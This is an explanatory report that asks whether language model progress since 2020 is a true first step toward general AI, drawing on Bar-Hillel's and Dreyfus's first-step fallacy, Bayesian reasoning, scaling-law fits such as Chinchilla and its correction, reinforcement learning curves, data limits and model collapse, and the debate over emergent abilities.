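# Is large language model progress since 2020 a true first step? The tests and the evidence

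## The first-step fallacy and the tests drawn from it

The first-step fallacy is the mistake of inferring from an early success that the same approach will reach the final goal. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel described it in the 1960s, with machine translation in mind, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus extended the criticism to artificial intelligence research in general. Critics, including Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West in 2025, now apply it to language models. These are the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they learn to predict the next piece of text.

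The goal is AI that does nearly all human cognitive work as well as capable people do. Language models have plainly improved since 2020, but it is much harder to say whether that improvement is a step toward the goal. A first-step test is a criterion for judging this before anyone has reached the goal.

### Bar-Hillel's case against automatic translation

When Bar-Hillel organized the first conference on machine translation, at MIT in June 1952, he was probably the only person in the world who spent more than half his time on the subject. By the end of 1958, he estimated, the field employed the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time workers and spent about three million dollars a year. Bar-Hillel (1960) surveyed what they had achieved in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*.

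Bar-Hillel granted that the early gains were real. Researchers had solved many problems quickly, and an expert reader could often make good sense of machine translations from Russian, German or French. Many in the field came to feel that a working system was close, which he called an illusion. The target was fully automatic translation as good as an experienced human translator's, and the problems solved so far were "just the simplest ones."

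Bar-Hillel's example is the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a short story in which Little John finds the toy box he has been looking for. A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. Every competent reader of English picks the enclosure without noticing the choice, because they know roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are. No dictionary or grammar of the time contained that knowledge. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum helped to start the field, had proposed that a machine could settle the meaning of any word by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works for intelligent readers, who also use their knowledge of the world.

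Bar-Hillel's colleagues always began by suggesting that the machine be given the knowledge. He answered that this would take a universal encyclopedia, an idea he thought too fanciful to discuss at length. People know an unlimited number of facts. For example, someone who knows that a room holds exactly eight chairs also knows that it holds more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on. People infer such facts when they need them. Bar-Hillel allowed that a machine might one day do the same, but he knew of no serious proposal for making one do it in the right circumstances.

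Two years later, Bar-Hillel added an example from physics. Grammatically, the protons in "slow neutrons and protons" may or may not be slow, but a physicist will usually know which the writer meant. In *The Future of Machine Translation*, published in the Times Literary Supplement, Bar-Hillel (1962) wrote that he now belonged to a growing minority who thought the field had reached an impasse and would probably not get out of it without a radical change of approach. He called complete automation "wholly utopian."

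The weak point of the pen argument is that Bar-Hillel claimed no existing or imaginable program could work out what "pen" meant in his sentence, but showed only that he could not imagine one. The MIT mathematician Seymour Papert made the same complaint against Dreyfus in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, saying that Dreyfus took his own inability to see how an algorithm could work as a reason to believe that none could. This reasoning reverses the first-step fallacy and is equally fallacious. Bar-Hillel also set aside talk of learning machines as premature at best, but by learning from text, later translation systems got much further than he had thought possible.

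His point about the order in which problems get solved has lasted better. He gave a numerical example in *A Demonstration of the Non-Feasibility of Fully-Automatic High-Quality Machine Translation*, the 1959 conference version of the argument. A Russian sentence of twenty words, each with two possible English renderings, has 2^20, or about a million, candidate translations. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves four with three renderings each, only 3^4, or 81, candidates remain. The program has eliminated more than 99.99% of the candidates, but a fifth of the words are still unresolved. Bar-Hillel used a borrowed name, the "80 per cent fallacy," for the mistake of thinking such a job is nearly finished. He wrote that the last 20% would take many times the effort of the first 80%, and that a few percent would remain impossible whatever anyone did.

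He later applied the argument to chess. According to Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023), he told a symposium in October 1967 that six or seven good opening moves do not show that a computer can play the rest of the game. The day before, Papert had told the same audience about a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT that played like a talented person with at least two years' experience. Bar-Hillel admitted that he seemed to be wrong, and afterwards went to MIT to play it. The program gave standard replies within a second or so until the tenth move, when Bar-Hillel played a move that no expert would recommend. It then computed for about a minute and a half and blundered badly. The test was well designed because it took the program away from the positions its author had prepared, but it would have been wrong as a verdict on computer chess,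 since a machine beat the world champion thirty years later.

### From Dreyfus's monkey to Mitchell's continuum

Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, credits Bar-Hillel with the "fallacy of the successful first step". He quotes a talk in which Bar-Hillel told AI researchers that the step from not doing something at all to doing it a little is much smaller than the step from doing it a little to doing it well. Dreyfus found this too generous because it treats the fallacy as underestimating the distance, when there may be no route to the goal. He argued that calling something even an easy first step requires a reason to believe that more steps of the same kind would eventually reach the goal, and that the steps so far might lead in the opposite direction.

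Dreyfus's main example was STUDENT, a program by Daniel Bobrow that solved algebra problems stated in English. It cut sentences at cue words such as "times" and "equals," treated the pieces as variables and tried to solve the resulting equations. Given the phrase "the number of times I went to the movies," it would multiply "the number of" by "I went to the movies." Bobrow carefully described the program's limits and then called it a first step toward communicating with computers in natural language. Dreyfus pointed out that five years had passed without the more sophisticated successor that Bobrow expected.

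Dreyfus returned to the subject in 2012 with a history of such fallacies in AI, again crediting Bar-Hillel. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes his definition from that history: the fallacy is the claim that the field has been "inching along a continuum" toward AI since its earliest programs, and that even a trivial improvement is therefore progress. The best-known image in this literature applies the same logic to the first monkey to climb a tree, which was then making progress toward landing on the moon. Hubert Dreyfus made the remark famous, but Mitchell attributes it to his brother Stuart, an engineer. White (2019), in *Dreyfus on the “Fringe”*, traces it to a paper that Hubert published in 2007.

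Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, lists the first-step fallacy first among four that she thinks make AI researchers overconfident. In her version, the mistake is to place narrow intelligence on a continuum with general intelligence. People called the chess computer Deep Blue a first step in an AI revolution, IBM called its Watson system a first step into a new era of computing, and GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, was called a "step toward general intelligence." Like Dreyfus, Mitchell says the recurring obstacle on this supposed continuum is common sense.

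Mitchell's fallacy concerns breadth, the distance between doing one task and doing them all, while Bar-Hillel's concerns depth, the distance between doing one task badly and doing it well. Deep Blue had depth but no breadth. GPT-3 was closer to the reverse, since it did a great many things, most of them rather badly. The AI researcher Richard Ngo made roughly this objection in the forum thread *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). He agreed that people underestimate the gap between tasks with almost unlimited training data and tasks with little, but he thought it misguided to deny that GPT-3 was a step toward general intelligence, because it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input. Critics who apply the fallacy to language models therefore have to rely more on Bar-Hillel's version than on Mitchell's.

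### The inference, premise by premise

Written out in full, first-step reasoning looks like this:

1. The approach has produced a result that no machine had produced before.
2. That result lies on the way to the goal, so getting better at it means getting closer.
3. The problems that remain are of the kind the approach has already solved.
4. Someone will be able to afford the remaining steps.
5. So further work on the approach will reach the goal.

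If the first four statements are true, the conclusion is reasonable. But enthusiasts usually give evidence only for the new result and assume the rest.

The monkey example shows that an early result may not be on the path to the goal. The monkey's height above the ground increases as it climbs, but height has almost nothing to do with getting to the moon. A single score for AI progress may likewise track something that has little to do with the goal. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) makes this criticism of benchmarks modelled on intelligence tests, whose users believe they are measuring something stable even though the evidence suggests otherwise. The pen sentence is a counterexample to a different assumption, that the remaining problems resemble the solved ones. Better dictionaries and grammars would never have supplied the size of a playpen. The "80 per cent fallacy" concerns the effort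 required. An approach that could eventually reach the goal can still be useless if each step takes ten times as much effort as the one before.

The conclusion could still be true even though this argument for it is bad. The people who made first-step claims about chess, for example, turned out to be right about chess.

The word "approach" in the list is also vague. Bar-Hillel predicted an impasse unless the method changed radically, but a defender of almost any program can say that later changes continued the original approach. Language models in 2026 differ a good deal from GPT-3. Two people can agree on every result and still disagree about whether GPT-3 was a first step, if one regards the additions as refinements and the other regards them as a new method.

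### How much an early success is worth

Dreyfus's demand is stronger than Bar-Hillel's warning. If a result can be called a first step only when there is a separate reason to believe the path leads to the goal, then the result alone is no evidence that it does. Dreyfus made this point about STUDENT. He argued that without the assumption that all orderly human behavior can be turned into rules for a computer, the program is a trick that "says nothing either for or against" machine understanding. This raises the question of whether early success is really no evidence at all.

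Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a way to check. Suppose an observer starts out giving an approach a probability of 0.2 of being a sound path and 0.8 of being a dead end. Then comes an early success. Suppose that sound paths produce a success like this 90% of the time and dead ends 50% of the time. (The numbers are invented, and only the pattern matters.) The revised probability is

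P(sound path | success) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.18 / 0.58 ≈ 0.31

The success moved the observer from 0.2 to 0.31, which is something, though hardly grounds for announcing a revolution. Now replace it with a harder test, one that dead ends pass only 10% of the time:

P(sound path | success) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

Sound paths do no better on the harder test than on the easy one, so the whole difference between the tests comes from how dead ends perform. A useful first-step test is therefore one that a dead-end method would probably fail, regardless of how impressive the result looks.

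Dreyfus is right only if dead ends show early success exactly as often as sound paths do. STUDENT may nearly meet that condition, because Bobrow chose algebra problems partly for how much they simplified the work. But the claim is too strong as a general rule, because sound paths nearly always show some early success and many dead ends never show any. An early success should therefore raise the probability that a path is sound, at least a little.

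Dead ends have produced impressive early results fairly often, judging by the history Mitchell tells. In 1958 the US Navy demonstrated the perceptron, a very simple neural network, and the New York Times reported that the Navy expected it to walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence. In the 1980s companies invested in expert systems, programs built from rules written down by human specialists, but these failed in situations the rules did not cover. However, the neural networks of the 1980s and 1990s also worked on simple examples and did not scale up to complex problems, so an observer in 1990 could reasonably have called them a dead end. With far more data and faster chips, networks of the same family later powered nearly every advance in AI that she lists for the 2010s. The 50% in the example is therefore a guess, and this history does not provide enough evidence for a much better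 one.

If an approach fails the harder test, the probability that it is a sound path drops from 0.2 to about 0.03, provided that sound paths pass the test 90% of the time at that stage of development. But young methods fail many tests, as Greenblatt's program did at move ten.

Passing more tests helps only to the extent that the results are independent. Two independent passes of the harder test would raise the observer's probability from 0.2 to about 0.95. If both passes have the same hidden cause, such as questions that leaked into the training data, the second adds nothing.

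### What a language model is

A language model is a neural network, a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next piece, usually a word or part of a word. To write, it picks a likely piece, adds it to the text and repeats.

The first stage of training a large language model is pretraining. The network predicts each next piece of text in a very large collection, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the pieces that actually came next. The loss measures how badly the model predicts. For a single piece, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct piece, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. Developers report the average loss over a great many pieces.

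Pretraining avoids Bar-Hillel's encyclopedia objection because nobody has to write the encyclopedia. Knowing how big playpens are helps a little in predicting sentences about them, so training favors parameters that capture something like that knowledge. It is unclear whether the result counts as knowledge. Mitchell warns of shortcut learning, in which a network finds statistical associations that give right answers for the wrong reasons, then fails when conditions change.

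Developers then usually train the model further to follow instructions, which makes it usable as an assistant. Since about 2024, leading developers have added a long stage of reasoning training. The model attempts problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics or programming, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to produce solutions like those that ended in a correct answer. Models trained this way also perform better with more test-time compute, which is computation used while answering, either for longer reasoning or for repeated attempts. Most serious use also involves a harness, the software around a model that feeds it inputs, stores its notes and carries out its actions.

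### Four tests

The four first-step tests in this report come from separate parts of the literature, and no single source gives a standard list. Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus had already posed an early version of each.

Returns to scale are smooth when performance keeps improving at a predictable rate as developers increase model size, data and computation. Dreyfus raised a similar question about Ross Quillian's program for storing word meanings, which held definitions of only 50 to 60 words. He asked whether the stored data would grow linearly or exponentially with each new entry. For language models, researchers mainly use scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate loss to model size, data and computation.

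The test of errors is whether mistakes become rarer as a system improves, and whether the remaining mistakes are of the same kind as before or a new kind. Bar-Hillel warned against translations that were smooth, grammatical and about 95% correct, because readers would have no way to spot the errors. The modern counterpart is hallucination, a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Bar-Hillel preferred a machine that offered alternatives when it was uncertain. This is similar to what researchers now call abstention, in which a model declines to answer or responds "I don't know."

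Success on new tasks means doing well on problems unlike those the developers prepared for. Marvin Minsky of MIT, an early leader of the field, suggested asking how one could extend any given program to larger domains, and Dreyfus used that question to criticize the programs in Minsky's own collection. Contamination and saturation spoil the evidence from benchmarks, the fixed sets of problems on which researchers score models. A benchmark is contaminated when its test items or close variants of them are in the training data. It is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them.

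The most direct test is whether the system does the work people wanted from it as well as the people who do that work now. Bar-Hillel's standard was the average qualified translator, who also makes mistakes. For longer work, a common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon at that rate fails half of the tasks that take a person two hours, so any reading of the figure should account for the work of Bar-Hillel's post-editor, who has to find and repair the failures.

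## Loss curves: what smooth scaling predicts and what it costs

The test of smooth returns has the most data because every pretraining run produces a final loss. Researchers can plot that loss against the number of parameters, the amount of text and the amount of computation (compute). These plots were so regular that they helped persuade developers to pay for much larger models.

### Fitting a scaling law

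To find a scaling law, researchers train many small models of different sizes on different amounts of text, record each model's final loss and fit a formula to the results. They can then use the formula to estimate a much larger model's loss from its size and amount of training data before paying to train it.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how loss changed with parameters, data and compute. They used models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens, the pieces of text that a model predicts. The loss followed a power law for each resource, meaning that it was proportional to the resource raised to a small negative power. The exponents were −0.076 for parameters, −0.095 for data and −0.050 for compute, so doubling the parameters lowered the loss by about 5%. A power law is a straight line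 on a chart with logarithmic axes, and they saw no bend in their lines over more than six orders of magnitude, though they noted that the loss must level off before it reaches zero.

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and fitted a formula with an explicit floor:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

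L is the final loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because a writer can continue almost any text in more than one way. A/N^a is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

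DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula predicts a loss of about 1.99 for Gopher, including 0.052 from the model's limited size and 0.251 from its limited training text. Hoffmann and colleagues used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its predicted loss is about 1.94, including 0.083 from size and 0.163 from text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of benchmarks.

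*Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes splitting a compute budget between parameters and data as the core purpose of a scaling law. The 2020 law got this split wrong, which shows that a smooth curve can still describe a wasteful way of training. Under that law, ten times the compute called for 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the text, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues recommended raising both equally. They traced part of the error to a training schedule that did not change with the amount of text.

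The 2022 fit had its own error. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colors of dots in a published chart. They noticed that the original margins of error were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. The fitting program had stopped too early, as the DeepMind team confirmed, and the team had also rounded an exponent too much. The corrected formula is

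L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

After the correction, the formula agreed with the advice to raise parameters and text equally, which the DeepMind team had also reached by two other methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later found discrepancies in the team's reported parameter counts, but these did not change the advice either.

The floor is much less certain. The two formulas give Chinchilla nearly the same loss, 1.94 and 1.97, but the first puts it 0.25 above the floor and the second only 0.16. Two fits to the same experiments therefore give quite different estimates of how much improvement is left in pretraining.

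### The price of each halving

If loss falls as compute to the power −p, halving the loss takes 2^(1/p) times as much compute. With the 2020 exponent of 0.05, that is 2^20, or about a million times as much.

The 2022 formula needs a different calculation because no amount of compute removes E, the floor on the loss. More compute can halve only the reducible part, which is the loss above that floor. Halving the first term takes 2^(1/0.34), or 7.7 times, as many parameters, and halving the second takes 2^(1/0.28), or 11.9 times, as many tokens. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so halving both terms takes 7.7 × 11.9, or about 91 times, as much compute.

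For Chinchilla, this would lower the total loss from 1.94 to 1.81, raising the model's typical (geometric mean) probability for the correct next token from 14.4% to 16.3%. Another halving would take 91 times as much compute again, or about 8,300 times the original amount, and would raise the probability to 17.3%, where the limit is 18.5%. Each step takes far more compute than the last and gains about half as much, but all of them lie on one smooth curve.

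The exponents might improve, and theorists have recently tried to explain them. Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that the exponents follow from features that nearly all current language models share, such as softmax, the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities. In their theory, the reducible loss falls as compute to the power −1/6, so halving it takes 64 times the compute. Published results from two model families, Chinchilla and Farseer, agree well with this prediction.

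| Fit | What is halved | Parameters | Tokens | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | Whole loss | about 25,000× | about 42× | about 1,000,000× |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Loss above the floor | 7.7× | 11.9× | 91× |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | Loss above the floor | 7.3× | 6.7× | 49× |
| Liu and Gore | Loss above the floor | 8× | 8× | 64× |

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, attribute the exponent to language instead. They measured how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, and how much a longer context reduces uncertainty about the next token. They used only these two statistics to predict the data exponents of small models trained on two collections of text. The two theories differ on whether the exponent depends on the data, but if either is right, developers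 cannot easily make the curve steeper. Liu and Gore expect better data and designs to change the coefficients, the equivalents of A and B, and suggest that a steeper curve would need a different class of model.

Better coefficients can still save a lot of money. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better datasets cut the compute needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Working at a larger scale, the AI company Magic used a new recipe to match the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese system, with about a fiftieth of the compute (*>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, 2026). But the new curve flattens like the old ones. Magic's loss on private code, in bits per byte of text, was 0.246, 0.222,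 0.202 and 0.194 in runs at roughly 10^21, 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 operations. The last tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.008, compared with 0.024 for the first.

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord calls the scaling laws evidence of "poor but predictable scaling." GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 used about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Ord argues that in most fields, needing 70 times the resources for each visible improvement would be proof that an approach was not scaling. He told 80,000 Hours in an interview that developers had halved the error by increasing compute a millionfold, that the next halving would take another millionfold increase, and that the one after that was probably out of reach.

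The millionfold figure somewhat overstates the problem because it comes from the formula without a floor. Measured against the part of the loss that training can remove, the price of a halving is between 49 and 91 times. Ord also treats the bend in Chinchilla's curve as a sign that returns are worse than a power law. A power law with a floor bends in the same way as it nears the floor, so the bend alone does not establish this. (There may be something to it, since Hoffmann and colleagues did report some curvature that they left for later work.)

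Ord's essay also explains that developers kept going because they could afford to multiply their spending many times over and the possible benefits were enormous. He cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, that training compute grew fourfold a year while better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year. Together these are equivalent to a twelvefold increase in compute each year. At that rate a 91-fold increase takes less than two years, compared with more than three from the fourfold growth alone. The expense is therefore a problem for the fourth premise of first-step reasoning, that someone will be able to afford the remaining steps, although developers have been able to afford each step so far.

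### Forecasts tested on larger runs

The best-known use of a loss curve to predict an unfinished training run is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after the GPT-4 run began, the team used this curve, and no partial results from the run, to predict GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data. The prediction was very accurate. This is much stronger evidence than a good fit to past runs, because a ten-thousandfold extrapolation could have gone wrong in many ways.

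OpenAI published the chart but not the details of the model, so outsiders could not repeat the exercise. Marin Community, an open project, has since done a smaller version with the suite of models that includes *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*. It registered a forecast in advance for the suite's largest run, a 25-billion-parameter model. The forecast was within 0.2% of the final loss and used 300 times less compute than the run.

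However, the standard formula does not extrapolate this well on its own. *Meta Models* (2026) compared several predictors on the same suite's seven largest runs. The Marin team's forecast was off by 0.018 on average, while a plain fit of the Chinchilla formula was off by 0.149. That is more than the reduction in loss Chinchilla would have gained from 91 times the compute. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found the same weakness in DeepMind's original data, where a formula fitted to low-compute runs predicted high-compute runs less accurately as the gap in compute widened. Accurate forecasts seem to depend on designers carefully adjusting the training recipe to behave the same way at every size.

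### The slowdown reports of 2024

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model had improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Reuters reported disappointing results at other labs and quoted Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying the gains from scaling pretraining had leveled off. Many people took this to mean the scaling laws no longer held.

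Reports of disappointing models did not show that the scaling laws had failed. The laws predict that equal increases in compute will bring smaller and smaller gains, so a disappointing model may still fall on the predicted curve. Developers can also stop increasing compute while the curve still holds. Ord (2025), in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, wrote that growth in pretraining compute had stalled, which would slow the fall in loss even if every exponent stayed the same.

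Much better evidence arrived in November 2026, when OpenAI published the loss of 13 base models (models before any later training) going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same set of OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Raschka (2026) takes the data as confirmation that, in the words of his title, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. Anthropic's loss has also fallen over time, according to a curve that its chief science officer published in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

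There was therefore no permanent plateau in 2024. The slow years in OpenAI's data fit the mood of the 2024 reports, but a single line through four years cannot show whether that autumn was unusual. The data also reveals little about the exponents, because its horizontal axis is date, not compute. OpenAI may have achieved the recent acceleration with larger runs, better data or better methods, and each would have different implications for the cost of the next step. All the test text is also code, and a lab that adds a lot of code to its training data would expect loss to fall faster on code than on text in general.

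### Curves for reasoning training and test-time compute

In September 2024, before the slowdown reports, OpenAI published a second kind of curve. It released o1, a model with extensive reasoning training, along with two charts of its accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for high school students. Accuracy rose in a roughly straight line with the compute used for reinforcement learning in one chart, and with the compute used while answering in the other. As Forethought's essay points out, the compute axes in both charts were logarithmic. Each additional point of accuracy therefore required multiplying the compute by a fixed factor, which is a steeper increase than a power law.

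Repeated attempts show how such a curve can arise. Suppose a model solves a problem on 1% of its tries. It has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, and about a 63% chance in a hundred. If a checker can pick out the right answer, extra compute can make up for a lack of skill, but a hundred tries take a hundred times as much compute as one. Longer reasoning usually uses compute better than repeated attempts do, because the model can build on its earlier steps.

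Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a straight line must bend eventually. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of computing on graphics processors to study the shape of the bend. They fitted an S-shaped curve, which in slightly simplified notation is

R = R0 + (Rmax − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^s)

R is the share of problems the model solves after training with compute C, and R0 is the share it solved at the start. Rmax is the ceiling, Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and s sets how steep the curve is. If s is 1, ten times Cmid gives 91% of the possible gain and a hundred times gives 99%.

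Khatri and colleagues fitted this curve to the first 50,000 hours of a run and correctly predicted the next 50,000. They extrapolated by only a factor of two, compared with ten thousand for GPT-4. They also found that higher numerical precision in one layer of the network raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, and that a larger model raised it too. Reasoning training on a fixed model and a fixed set of problems therefore has strongly diminishing returns, but changing the method or the model may raise the ceiling.

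A year later, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) concluded that fitted ceilings do not establish how good a model can eventually become. A straight line and an S-curve fitted the measured scores about equally well but diverged at higher compute, and which one extrapolated better varied by run and benchmark. Nobody has yet published a forecast for reasoning training like the one for GPT-4.

Ord argues that most of the gains from reasoning training come from letting models use longer chains of thought, with less improvement at a fixed length of answer. If he is right, part of the recent progress adds a cost each time the model answers, unlike pretraining, which a developer pays for once and spreads over every user.

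### Running out of text and model collapse

Every formula above assumes that D can keep growing. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human-written text was about 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would use it up between 2026 and 2032. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated, by one of their methods, that a 10-trillion-parameter model would need 292 trillion tokens for the most efficient training, which is nearly all of that stock.

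The formula makes this limit look less serious. With D fixed at 300 trillion tokens, the data term is about 0.04 under the 2022 values and 0.01 under the corrected ones, compared with 0.16 and 0.08 for Chinchilla. A developer who trained on all that text would already have removed most of the loss that more text can remove. But the formulas were fitted to at most 500 billion tokens, so these estimates extrapolate by a factor of 600. Average loss also gives little weight to rare subjects, where more text might matter most.

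Developers can also reuse text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found that up to four passes over the same data worked almost as well as new text, and that further passes helped less and less until they added nothing. Liu and Gore go further and argue that the number of training steps is the real constraint, and that a model can keep improving by reusing a dataset that is large and varied enough. Patel and Han's results suggest that better text selection has helped more than better model design.

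Another possible source is text written by models, but some researchers fear that training on it leads to model collapse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in Nature in 2024 that language models trained on their own output lose diversity and eventually produce text unlike the original data. In their setup, each generation of the model learns only from the previous generation's output. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) analyzes this setup mathematically.

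*RAG Collapse* (2026) explains the mechanism with a die. Suppose you roll a fair die ten times and make a new die whose weights match the results. If no 2 came up, the new die can never roll one, and neither can any die made from its rolls. Ten rolls miss at least one face about 73% of the time, so faces disappear quickly. A language model similarly loses rare facts and unusual phrasings first.

The standard reply is that developers can keep the original rolls. According to *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025), later studies proposed keeping some of the human-written data and adding generated text to it. If the first ten rolls stay in the data, no face that appeared in them can disappear. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) argues that researchers use the term for several different effects, and that the most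 alarming predictions depend on conditions unlike those in which developers train models. Reasoning training is a strong counterexample to the simple fear that models get worse when they learn from their own output. The model learns from its own solutions, but checking which answers are correct adds information that the model did not have.

Collapse is therefore real, but it results from a procedure that a competent developer would avoid. A milder problem remains because generated text is spreading across the web and developers cannot always recognize it. Epoch's projected window for exhausting human text opened in 2026, the year OpenAI's loss fell fastest, so scarcity has evidently not stopped loss from falling yet. Outsiders cannot tell how close it is to doing so, because leading labs rarely publish how much text they use or how much of it is model-generated.

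### No point marked as the goal

The only special point on a loss curve is its floor, E, which marks perfect prediction of text. A model that reached it would predict people's mistakes as often as people make them. No value of the loss corresponds to the skill of an experienced translator or a competent accountant, so we could not use even an exact forecast of next year's loss to work out how far models are from matching them. Particular abilities may also appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly.

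A dead-end method for learning from text could also have a smooth loss curve, so by Bayes' rule the smoothness should not change anyone's mind very much about whether language models are a true first step. The successful forecasts are good evidence that developers can predict how more compute will affect the loss, but they give little reason to think that a lower loss leads to the goal.

Models can also improve without any change in the loss curve. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models with roughly equal pretraining losses. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

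## From loss to ability: are gains on tasks smooth too?

A falling loss is useful only if it makes models better at tasks such as translation, arithmetic and programming. Loss and task performance are only loosely related, because loss averages over every token in a text, while success on a task may depend on only a few of them. Loss can therefore fall smoothly while the score on a task stays near zero and then jumps. Researchers first argued over whether such jumps were real, and later built measures of overall ability that rise quite regularly.

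### Emergent abilities and all-or-nothing scoring

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The paper gathered dozens of examples from published results. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until scores jumped at about 2 × 10^22 training operations (13 billion parameters). Scores for Google's LaMDA models jumped at 10^23 operations (68 billion parameters). On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing.

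One of their examples resembles Bar-Hillel's problem with "pen." The Word in Context benchmark asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one worked example, and its developers suspected that the network's design or training objective was at fault. Chinchilla failed too. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and no major change of design, then beat chance. An observer in 2020 could have reasonably but wrongly concluded that the approach would never work for this task.

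Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from how the tasks were scored. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they replotted results with continuous measures and found mostly smooth improvement, though they acknowledged that some real jumps might exist.

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10. The share of fully right answers is then 0.1% when p is 0.50, 11% at 0.80, 35% at 0.90 and 90% at 0.99. A chart of fully right answers would therefore hide most of the model's early progress.

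Tokens in real text are not independent, and some matter far more than others. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a measurement in which 9% of tokens in natural text were "key" tokens. How well a model predicted those tokens was closely related to its success on tasks, while how well it predicted the rest was almost unrelated. If only one token in a ten-token answer is hard, the share of correct answers rises in step with accuracy on that token, without a jump.

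Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the reply. On six of their tasks, they found that loss improved in small models whose scores were still near chance. But they pointed out that several of their examples were multiple-choice tests, where the model makes a single choice, so errors cannot compound across a long answer.

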